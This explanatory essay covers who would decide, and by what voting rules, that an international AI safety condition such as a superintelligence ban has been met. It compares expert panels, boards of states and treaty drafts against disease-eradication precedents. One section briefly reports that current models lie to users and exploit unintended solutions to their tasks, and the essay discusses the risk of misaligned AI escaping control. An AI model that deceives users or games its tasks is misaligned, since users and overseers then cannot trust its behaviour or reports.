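# Who decides that an international AI safety condition has been met, and by what vote

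## What it means to rule that a safety condition has been met

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict the most advanced systems until there is good reason to believe that developers can build them safely. One of the shortest is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at practically all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and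 the institute reports 71,390 signatures on its page.

Together, the two requirements form a safety condition, which is what must be true before an agreement permits a restricted activity. A clearance is a ruling that the condition has been met, and it lifts or eases the restriction. The Statement does not specify who would give a clearance.

Suppose that in 2035 a company announces that it can build superintelligence safely and asks governments to lift the ban. To find out whether scientists agree, someone has to decide whom to ask (machine learning researchers, national academies or the company's own staff) and what share of them makes a broad consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance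 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. Even if a later survey found that this share had fallen to 15% or 5%, someone would still have to decide whether that was low enough to meet the condition.

Public buy-in is no easier to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. Those figures measure support for the ban, so lifting it would take a different poll, and whoever chose the question and the countries would strongly influence the result.

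The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two requirements necessary but not sufficient for ending the prohibition. Even if everyone agreed that both held, the prohibition would stand until somebody decided to end it. It would be unfair to expect more detail from a one-sentence appeal, but a treaty would have to supply the missing parts.

### Four separate questions

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Their plan helps distinguish four questions that are easily confused.

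1. Who gathers the evidence? Under the plan, inspectors have physical access to the specialized chips on which companies train AI, intelligence and police agencies look for undeclared chips, and interviews and whistleblowers help to expose forbidden research.
2. Who assesses it? Chip records and test scores do not add up to a verdict by themselves, and somebody has to judge what they show. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and the verification.
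3. Who rules? An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and it can admit others.
4. What holds if nobody rules? This is the default. Where the plan requires approval for a training run (the long computation that produces a model), a run without approval may not start.

Treaties commonly have a technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff, inspect, assess and report, while the member states make the ruling. A promise of "independent scientific assessment" can therefore mean very little, because a council of governments is free to ignore the scientists unless the treaty limits its discretion. If the scientists hold the power to rule but depend on the companies for all their evidence, they will see what the companies choose to show them. The default outcome when no ruling is made can matter more than either problem. If a training run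 could go ahead after ninety days without a ruling, its supporters would only need to delay the vote past that deadline.

### Decision rules and the two errors

A decision rule sets out who may rule on a question, how many of them must agree, and what happens if they do not. Scher and colleagues would measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. They would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs alone. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory wants to train a model with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and needs approval from a board of nine states (the board is not part of their plan). If six states vote for clearance, two vote against and one abstains, the decision rule determines whether the run may go ahead.

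| Decision rule | What clearance needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of members | 5 of 9 | Cleared |
| Qualified majority, two thirds of members | 6 of 9 | Cleared |
| Qualified majority, three quarters of members | 7 of 9 | Not cleared |
| Qualified majority, three quarters of votes cast | 6 of 8 | Cleared |
| Consensus | No formal objection | Not cleared if either opponent objects |
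| Majority, with a veto for some members | 5 of 9 and no veto | Depends on whether an opponent holds a veto |

A qualified majority is any required share above one half. The two rows for three quarters differ only in how they treat the abstention, but that difference reverses the outcome. In diplomacy, consensus means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because no member formally objects, so a single objection prevents it. The "scientific consensus" of the Statement is different because scientists can broadly agree even when a few vocally dissent.

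A veto is one member's power to block a decision alone. In a very small body, the distinctions in the table disappear. In a council of only the United States and China, for example, any majority rule would give each a veto, because more than half of two is two. A veto over ending a measure already in force, such as an AI ban, is a reverse veto. It lets one member keep the measure in place against the wishes of all the others.

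Under any rule, the board can make two kinds of error. A wrongful clearance is a ruling that the condition is met when it is not. The laboratory then trains its model, and nobody can control it. A wrongful refusal is a failure to rule that the condition is met when it is. The training run would have been harmless, and any good the model might have done is lost or delayed. Wrongful refusals include both voting the request down and never reaching a vote, because the laboratory waits in either case.

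Scher and colleagues worry far more about wrongly ruling that the condition has been met than about wrongly ruling that it has not, since a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could not be undone. They also acknowledge that restriction would mean forgoing benefits from AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and losing the American lead.

### Breach and clearance

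International bodies have more experience with noncompliance findings, which are formal rulings that a state has broken its obligations. These resemble clearance in that the same states may sit on the same board, read reports from the same inspectors and vote under the same rule. The two kinds of ruling differ in who benefits when the states fail to agree.

The effect of a deadlocked board depends on what it has been asked to decide. Suppose some members suspect that a state has secretly carried out a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the board splits, there is usually no penalty, and the state carries on. If it splits over a laboratory's request for permission to do restricted work, the restriction usually stays, and the laboratory has to wait.

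The effect of a demanding voting rule therefore depends on whether the vote is to find a breach or to grant a clearance. Requiring three quarters of the votes makes it harder to rule against a suspected cheat, but also harder for an applicant to win clearance. A veto holder can block breach findings against itself and its friends, or block a clearance to hold back a rival. The best-known disputes before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concern breaches, so a voting rule that looks safe on that record may work quite differently when the vote is on whether to let something begin.

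Drafters can reverse either default. A treaty might oblige an accused state to suspend the disputed activity until the board has ruled, or let a restriction expire unless the members renew it. A dispute over clearance can also become a dispute over breach. A state that thinks the board has wrongfully refused its request may start the run anyway. The board must then decide whether there has been a breach, and deadlock on that question helps the state. Members who can block clearances therefore have less power than it seems if they cannot also get a breach finding passed.

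### Why the ruling needs judgement

The choice of judge matters because tests of AI models give only partial evidence of safety. A model's behavior comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, rather than from code that developers write line by line. Scher and colleagues describe the result as "effectively opaque to human observers" and write that nobody can say with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike those of its training. Judges therefore have to infer from a model's behavior in a test how it would behave elsewhere, and competent people can differ on that inference. Scher and colleagues also point to current models that lie to users and exploit unintended solutions to their tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and such conduct makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence that a model is safe.

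The FLOP thresholds rely on a simpler, objective count that inspectors can in principle check, but somebody still has to decide where to set them and when to move them. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose low numbers. At least two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), are already above their upper limit. Any fixed threshold also allows more capable models each year, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same amount of computation.

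A second difficulty would remain even with perfect tests, because judges who agree on the facts can still weigh the two possible errors differently. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that the condition is not met, and suppose that a judge regards a wrongful clearance as *W* times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the harm of a wrongful refusal is counted as 1, clearing has an expected harm of *pW* and refusing has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The judge should therefore clear only if *p* is below 1/(1 + *W*). That limit is about 4.8% for a judge who sets *W* at 20 and about 1% for one who sets it at 100. If both accept an estimate of 2% for *p*, the first should clear and the second should refuse.

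No experiment can measure *W*, because it depends on how one weighs a catastrophe against years of forgone benefit, and on who would bear each. Scher and colleagues hold that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they point out that the nuclear industry and others take stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This is a good argument against accepting a 10% risk, but it gives less help to a board faced with an estimate of 0.1% and a long list of patients who might benefit from the model. Negotiators could take the choice of *W* away from the judges by writing a maximum risk into the treaty. The negotiators would then be making the value judgement themselves, and the judges would still have to estimate *p* from partial evidence.

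### How things stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement appears to hold back advanced AI until a decision-making body has found it safe. Scher and colleagues, who propose such an agreement, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

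The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, do have a dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi later that month, the White House announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) and a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two sides would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Such a threshold would determine when one government should contact the other, but not whether a training run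 may go ahead.

The next round was due in November, and two previews of it came closer to discussing clearance. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to Chinese state television, listed shared grades of AI risk among the possible topics, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. Agreed grades could become part of a common safety condition. Exchanging test methods would not amount to joint assessment, since each government could still judge its own companies' models alone.

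Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, and they have yet to decide what level of human participation would be enough. The Statement on Superintelligence also sets a condition without saying who would decide whether it has been met.

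The dialogue had a separate date, which UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month and proposed developers' duties before release as the next topic. It is not established whether the dialogue took place or whether thresholds or joint assessment came up.

Who should rule is still a matter of proposals, which take four main positions. Some would have independent scientists rule, because the decision depends on evidence and they should have the least to gain from either answer. Others prefer a board of states that votes by majority, so that no single government can block a clearance or push one through. A third group would give the leading AI powers a veto, arguing that the United States and China will not join an agreement that can overrule them on a matter this important. A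 fourth would write fixed tests into the agreement and leave the judges little to decide beyond whether a system has passed.

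## The case for letting independent scientists rule

The argument for expert rule starts from the claim that whether an AI system is safe is a question of fact. If a system would escape its developers' control, governments cannot change that by voting that it is safe, so the decision should go to the people most likely to read the evidence correctly. Governments also have a stake in the answer. Whatever the tests show, a country whose companies lead the field gains if the system is cleared, and a country whose companies trail may gain if it is not. Scientists who serve in a personal capacity should have less to gain from either outcome. Having several scientists decide may also help, since jury theorems show that, under certain conditions, a majority of competent judges is right more often than a single judge.

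Supporters also expect governments to find a ruling by independent scientists harder to dismiss. A state that loses a council vote can blame its opponents' alliances, but that excuse is weaker when its own leading researchers have signed the finding alongside researchers from rival states.

Companies have stakes as well. Gardels argues in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that investment and national security worries have put the least cautious in charge of AI development, and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct this. His article reports a statement from a 2024 meeting in Venice of Chinese and Western researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. They wanted developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is low. For models whose capabilities pass an early-warning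 threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Experts would thus rule within each country's own system, and states would then work to recognize one another's arrangements. A treaty would need a single panel or some rule for combining the decisions of national panels.

### How scientists certified the end of smallpox

The best precedent comes from medicine. In May 1980 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted a finding by a commission of experts that smallpox no longer circulated anywhere. This clearance allowed countries to drop two expensive precautions, routine vaccination and the vaccination requirement for international travelers. If the finding had been wrong, a growing number of unvaccinated people would have been exposed to a disease that was still spreading, while wrongly refusing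 clearance would have kept every country paying for unnecessary vaccinations.

The WHO ran the smallpox eradication campaign and could have announced the result itself. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, explains that it did not because its staff had a stake in success and, however objective they were, "other scientists would be justified in questioning that objectivity". In its earlier malaria program, the WHO had put its own people on the teams that assessed whether an area was free of the disease. For smallpox, it wanted judges who were independent of both the WHO and the country under review.

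Each country where smallpox had recently been endemic first wrote a detailed report on its last outbreaks and its system for finding new cases. An international commission then visited, usually for a few weeks, to check the report, and its members decided for themselves which villages and clinics to see. The WHO chose the members in discussion with national health authorities and looked for critical people whose opinion would carry weight at home and abroad. After the first two commissions, it rarely appointed officials of the country under review. It also appointed one or two members from the countries most at risk of importing smallpox from that country, which gave seats to people with a great deal to lose from a wrongful clearance. An AI treaty could copy this by reserving places for experts from countries that have no laboratory seeking permission but would share in any disaster.

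No commission could examine more than a tiny part of a population, so its members mainly tested whether the search would have found smallpox if there had been any. Chickenpox was useful for this because health workers sometimes confused it with smallpox, so a surveillance system that caught most chickenpox cases would very likely have caught smallpox too. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed active case that had spread from person to person. Nobody collected the money, but asking people whether they had heard of the reward was a good way to check how thoroughly the search teams had worked. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested more than 4,200 specimens in 1978 and again in 1979, and none collected after October 1977 contained the virus.

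A commission could rule only after two years of active surveillance without a known case. According to the chapter, the two-year period was an arbitrary choice, which an expert meeting adopted in 1967 "without much discussion". Later experience gave it better support. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after transmission had apparently stopped, well within the required 104 weeks. The WHO's smallpox staff came to believe that one year would be enough where surveillance was good, but kept the two-year requirement.

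In 1978 the WHO's Director-General appointed a Global Commission, chaired by the Australian scientist Frank Fenner, to decide whether smallpox had been eradicated worldwide. It relied on visits and detailed reports for the 79 countries that needed special attention and accepted signed government declarations from the rest. On 9 December 1979, all twenty members present at its final meeting signed the certificate of eradication.

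These members were less detached than the principle of independence suggests. They included a Soviet deputy minister of health and a Philippine under-secretary of health. The head of the WHO's smallpox unit served as the Commission's secretary, and his unit drafted the final report with a consultant's help. The mixture of nationalities and the amount of evidence probably protected the ruling more than the members' distance from governments did.

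After the Commission signed its report, the report still needed acceptance by the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states meet. The delegates of all 155 states accepted it. The scientists therefore established the fact, but the states kept the formal power to reject their finding. This arrangement worked because no state had a reason to use that power.

Even with a simple criterion, the Commission had to use some discretion. In August and September 1978, Birmingham, England, had a smallpox outbreak linked to a university laboratory that was experimenting with the virus. If those cases had restarted the waiting period, the ruling could not have come until the autumn of 1980. The Commission treated them like well-contained cases imported from abroad, which the definition of eradication did not count. This was reasonable, because the United Kingdom had been free of endemic smallpox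 since 1934, but a member who wanted a delay would have had a respectable argument for one.

### Polio and the standing commissions

Polio certification turned the smallpox procedure into a permanent system. *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication* (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017) describes its three levels. National polio programs appoint the members of national committees, which gather the evidence but cannot certify. Regional commissions of outside experts review that evidence and certify whole WHO regions. The global commission consists of the chairs of the six regional commissions.

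According to *Polio-Free Certification and Lessons Learned*, a region qualifies for polio-free certification when every country in it meets three conditions. The country must have gone at least three years without transmission of indigenous wild virus, under surveillance sensitive enough to detect it. It must also be able to detect and respond to imported virus, and have made substantial progress toward securing laboratory stocks of the virus. In 2015 the global commission declared type 2, one of the three types of wild poliovirus, eradicated; the last case had occurred in 1999. The declaration allowed the worldwide vaccine switch of 2016.

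Datta and colleagues set out the bodies, criteria and evidence in some detail but give no voting rule for any of the commissions. Experts who expect to agree can manage without one, but a panel ruling on advanced AI could hardly count on agreement.

The polio commission also gave its members more discretion when the evidence became harder to interpret. The weakened live virus in the oral vaccine can change and start to spread where too few people are immune. The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication's *Summary Report from the Twenty-fourth Meeting of the Global Commission* contains the principles it approved in November 2023 for certifying that such spread has stopped. They call for a flexible waiting period of at least two years, depending on the quality of surveillance, past vaccine coverage, the risk from neighboring regions and several other factors.

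### Why AI would be harder to certify

Smallpox was unusually easy to certify as eradicated. The virus had no animal host and did not lie dormant in people. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not spread the disease, so if nobody was visibly ill, there was no smallpox. *The Certification of Eradication* notes that this criterion would be impossible for tuberculosis or plague. AI is closer to tuberculosis, because a model that behaves well throughout its tests may still behave badly later.

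The smallpox commissions could also look back on two years without a known case. A panel asked to clear the first superintelligence would have no such record, because nobody would have built the system yet. However long the panel watched weaker systems, it would still have to judge whether their good behavior would carry over to a stronger one.

The interests were different too. No government lost anything when a commission certified its neighbor free of smallpox, and vaccinating again could have corrected a mistake. Clearing an American laboratory would matter a great deal to China, and a mistake might be permanent. The eradication record is good evidence that states will accept a ruling by scientists when the facts are clear and everyone wants the same outcome, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept one when the facts are disputed and the ruling favors one great power over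 another.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which is the AI proposal closest to expert rule. The treaty would rely on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation in training would need audits of their models, security and risk management.

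The institutes would set and revise the threshold, approve how often models are evaluated during development, and examine the models with access to some or all of their inner workings. They could also demand safety cases. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states would have to make sure that its development paused. An international research laboratory would not be exempt. Scholefield and colleagues write that the treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

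They do not explain how the institutes would reach a decision together, which is a serious gap because the wording sets two different standards. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while in the next, development pauses if they determine that it does. These standards lead to the same result when all the institutes agree, but they can lead to opposite results when the institutes are divided.

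The default is unclear in the cases where it would matter. Suppose ten institutes examine a model. Six are convinced that the risk is acceptable, and the other four have doubts but are not prepared to call it unacceptable. If the network has to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, somebody must decide whether six out of ten is enough, and the developer has to stop if it is not. If the developer has to stop only when the network finds the risk unacceptable, the developer may carry on, because no institute has found that.

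Ten institutes might also be unable to examine the same model. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would need to accept one another's results. The American institute might then rule on American models and a Chinese one on Chinese models. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work. A treaty would have to settle which of them took part and whether they had one vote or five.

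The institutes are also government bodies. They have no product to sell, so the worry about companies doesn't apply to them, but their budgets and directors depend on states with a stake in the ruling. A vote among them might look much like a vote among their governments, with better-informed delegates. The same governments would have to enforce a pause, so a state that disagreed with the network could choose not to enforce it.

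The experts also do not yet claim to be able to do the job. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the British institute that evaluations cannot currently serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a poor score on difficult biology questions is fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot answer them probably cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. A high score does not settle whether the model could help, because answering questions is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. Scientists could therefore clear weak models with some confidence, but they would have much less evidence for judging the powerful ones that a treaty is meant to control.

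The case for expert rule still holds, because if nobody can tell whether a system is safe, a body that admits this is better than one that votes for clearance anyway. But the scientists would refuse clearance many times in a row, and they would come under heavy pressure to find something they could agree to.

### The expert bodies that already exist

Governments have given scientists a formal role on AI through three existing bodies, but none of these bodies can make a binding ruling on whether a system is safe.

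The International AI Safety Report is the least formal. The British government commissioned it, Bengio chairs it, and 33 countries contributed to the January 2025 edition. It reviews the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, and developers don't need its approval. A report has the advantage over a ruling that it can describe a disagreement without resolving it. The 2025 edition raised the possibility of human extinction from loss of control, a risk on which experts differ widely. A panel with the power to clear a system would have to decide yes or no despite that disagreement.

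The United Nations has a more official body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, writes that the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. They are to report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel's job is to assess existing research, and it has no authority to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

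The scientific panel's members were selected in an expert stage and then a political one. According to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and those chosen serve in a personal capacity. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which approved them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

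The United States objected more to the panel itself than to any individual on it. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* summarizes the objection as a complaint that the mandate went too far. There may have been a narrower concern behind Ukraine's abstention, which the news aggregator Particle attributes to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. One would expect this kind of dispute over a panel with real power.

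The list won by a wide margin among the states that voted, but the 117 in favor make up only 61% of the Assembly's 193 members. It would have failed if the rules had required two thirds of all members, or 129 votes. More importantly, the country that is home to several of the leading AI companies rejected a panel that can only write reports. It is hard to see why its government would accept a ruling on those companies from scientists appointed in the same way, however respected they are, if it disputes their right to judge at all.

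The European Union's AI Act connects scientific advice to enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the Commission a formal, reasoned warning called a qualified alert. The Commission sets the procedure for issuing alerts and decides whether to respond by demanding information, evaluating the model or ordering the developer to act.

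The European panel can therefore start a process but not finish it. A developer does not need the panel's approval to release a model, so if the experts cannot agree on an alert, the model stays on the market. A treaty could reverse that default and make training wait until a similar panel had approved it, but the EU has not given its scientists that role.

### Who sets the acceptable risk

The main objection to expert rule is that the scientists would decide how much risk everyone else must live with. They may know more than others about how likely an AI system is to escape control, but that gives them no special authority on how to weigh a wrongful clearance against a wrongful refusal. An expert may vote for or against clearance simply because they are less or more cautious than the public.

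The usual reply is that states should set the acceptable level of risk in advance and leave the experts only to apply it. Nuclear safety offers a model. Scholefield and colleagues mention a United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission goal that the chance of damage to a reactor's core be less than 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can argue about whether a design meets that figure without deciding whether the figure is right.

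The reply is persuasive in principle, but existing proposals and precedents do not follow it closely. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty refers to quantified limits for safety cases but gives no figure and leaves the institutes to determine which risks are unacceptable. Experts also chose the criteria for disease eradication, including the two-year wait for smallpox and the flexible period for vaccine-derived polio. That caused little trouble because everyone agreed on the goal of zero cases. The risk from advanced AI will never be zero, and governments disagree about how much to accept.

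A numerical limit also works only if the evidence is precise enough to compare with it. Suppose a treaty allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and the five members of a panel estimate a system's risk at 1 in 500, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The median, 1 in 20,000, meets the limit, but the average, about 1 in 2,200, does not. If the panel may choose how to combine its estimates, it is again deciding how much risk to accept.

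States could close this gap by writing the method into the treaty as well. They might require every member's estimate, or a clear majority of the estimates, to fall below the limit. The experts would then have only a factual question to answer, as supporters of expert rule intended. With the tests now available, though, the stricter rule would probably prevent any system near superintelligence from being cleared. Supporters of a ban might welcome that, but a government that expects to gain from such systems would have less reason to sign.

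## The case for a majority vote on a board of states

Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten people everywhere. If that is right, clearing a laboratory in California also puts people in Kenya and Indonesia at risk, and they have no say over an expert panel. Their governments answer to them, at least in democracies, and would have to enforce the ruling, so supporters of a board of states want governments to decide.

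Majority voting is meant to stop one government from blocking the board's decisions. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty faced this problem in 1996, when the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, could not agree on the text. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later: the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) reports that Australia then took the treaty to the United Nations, where 158 states voted for it and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also voted in June 2018 to create a team that would identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal easily won the two-thirds majority it needed, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

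The test-ban vote also shows the limits of a majority, which could adopt the treaty's text without India's agreement but could not make India join. The treaty cannot enter into force until every state on a named list has ratified it. India is on that list and has not ratified, and the treaty is still not in force.

### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets out a detailed plan for majority voting in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat under a Director-General, and an Executive Council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United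 States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) would each have a seat, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread across the world's regions. The Security Council also has five permanent and ten elected members, but on MIRI's council every member would have one vote and nobody would have a veto.

The council needs two thirds of its members, or ten states, for a quorum. It takes a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General. A carve-out, which exempts an activity that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, also needs a two-thirds majority. Other decisions need only a simple majority, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a site where a state is suspected of breaking the rules.

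The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The agency tests models trained within the existing limits to help it judge whether those limits should change. If it came to believe that runs of up to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP were safe, the Director-General could propose the new limit to the council on the secretariat's behalf, and would then try to bring the members to a consensus. If they had not reached one after 24 hours, they would vote, and the change would pass if a majority of the members "present and voting" accepted it.

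The words "present and voting" could let a minority of the council raise the limit. At the OPCW they cover only votes for and against, as the disarmament website The Trench explains, so abstentions don't count. If MIRI's council followed that practice, its 15 members could raise the limit by seven votes to five, with three abstentions. With only ten members present and four abstaining, four votes to two would be enough, even if the two were the United States and China. The opponents' one defense would be to stay away. Six absences would leave the council one short of a quorum, so the five permanent members and one ally could prevent any vote.

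The required majorities are also poorly matched to the stakes. An exemption that lets one medical project exceed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs two thirds of the council, but raising the limit for every developer needs only a simple majority of those voting. A group of states that failed to win the exemption could ask the secretariat to propose a higher limit instead. MIRI presents the text as an illustration by people who are not policymakers, so this may be an oversight. An easy fix would be to require at least as large a majority for raising the general limit as for granting an exemption.

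The Director-General can also change the FLOP limits immediately and alone when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This suits a sudden need for tighter rules. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could cut the limit to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP the same day. But if the council then split evenly, the old and now more dangerous limit would return a month later. The draft also allows emergency changes that loosen the limits. A Director-General who thought a defensive AI system was urgently needed could raise the limit, and a developer might finish a training run before the 30 days were up, so the model would exist even if the council then restored the limit.

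A different 30-day rule covers individual runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which states must report in advance. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, so it would approve a run by accident only if it missed the deadline, which might happen if it were overworked.

The most important clearance, permission to build superintelligence, would need the agreement of every party. The draft's first article forbids superintelligence, and all parties must accept any amendment to an article, so any one of them could keep the ban in place. Changing the voting rules would also require unanimity. The council could still keep raising the FLOP limit by majority vote. This arrangement makes sense if adjusting the limit is routine and ending the ban is not. But the two decisions are hard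 to separate because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and a majority could unintentionally raise the limit past that amount.

### The 2023 draft for a global compute cap

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), is much less specific about how decisions would be made. It would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially also 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10<sup>21</sup>. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as algorithms improve. The draft contains no voting rule for these meetings and does not specify whether the parties can change a threshold or only discuss it.

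An international agency would have the power to adjust the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate its creation in good faith. Until they agreed to create it, the cap would probably stay the same, even if it had become far too high. The agency could lift the moratorium if it acquired "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. Miotti does not explain who within the agency would judge the evidence, or by what vote.

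The agency would also research how to control powerful AI, so it might have to judge the success of its own work. To avoid this problem, the World Health Organization appointed outside commissions to certify the end of smallpox. A board of states could serve the same purpose, provided that its members did not rely solely on the agency's researchers to assess the evidence.

### How existing treaties set the majority

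Existing arms control treaties require different majorities for different kinds of vote. The test-ban treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, provides for a council of 51 states. The council decides procedural matters by a majority of all members and, unless the treaty sets another figure, substantive matters by two thirds of all members. The conference of all parties first delays a vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, much as MIRI's council would. It then requires two thirds of those present and voting, while MIRI's council would require a simple majority.

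Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two thirds of all council members, or 28 of 41, to approve decisions on substance. Challenge inspections follow a different rule. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The test-ban treaty instead requires 30 votes in favor of an inspection. An evenly split council would therefore allow an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty but block one under the test-ban treaty.

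| Decision | Votes needed | If the vote falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: stop a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban: approve an inspection | 30 of 51 | No inspection |
| Test ban: stop an inspection after the team's progress report | 26 of 51 | The inspection continues |
| Test ban: allow inspectors to drill | 26 of 51 | No drilling |
| Test ban: reject the team's advice to end an inspection | 34 of 51 | The inspection ends |
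| MIRI draft: raise the training limit | Majority of those voting | The limit stays |

The table gives some support for varying the required majority with the stakes. Starting an inspection on a state's territory takes more votes than letting the inspectors drill once they are there. The treaties also give weight to expert advice, since the test-ban council needs 34 votes to keep an inspection going when its own inspectors want to stop. An AI board could have a similar rule, under which a simple majority could follow the technical secretariat's recommendation against clearance but only a much larger one could override it.

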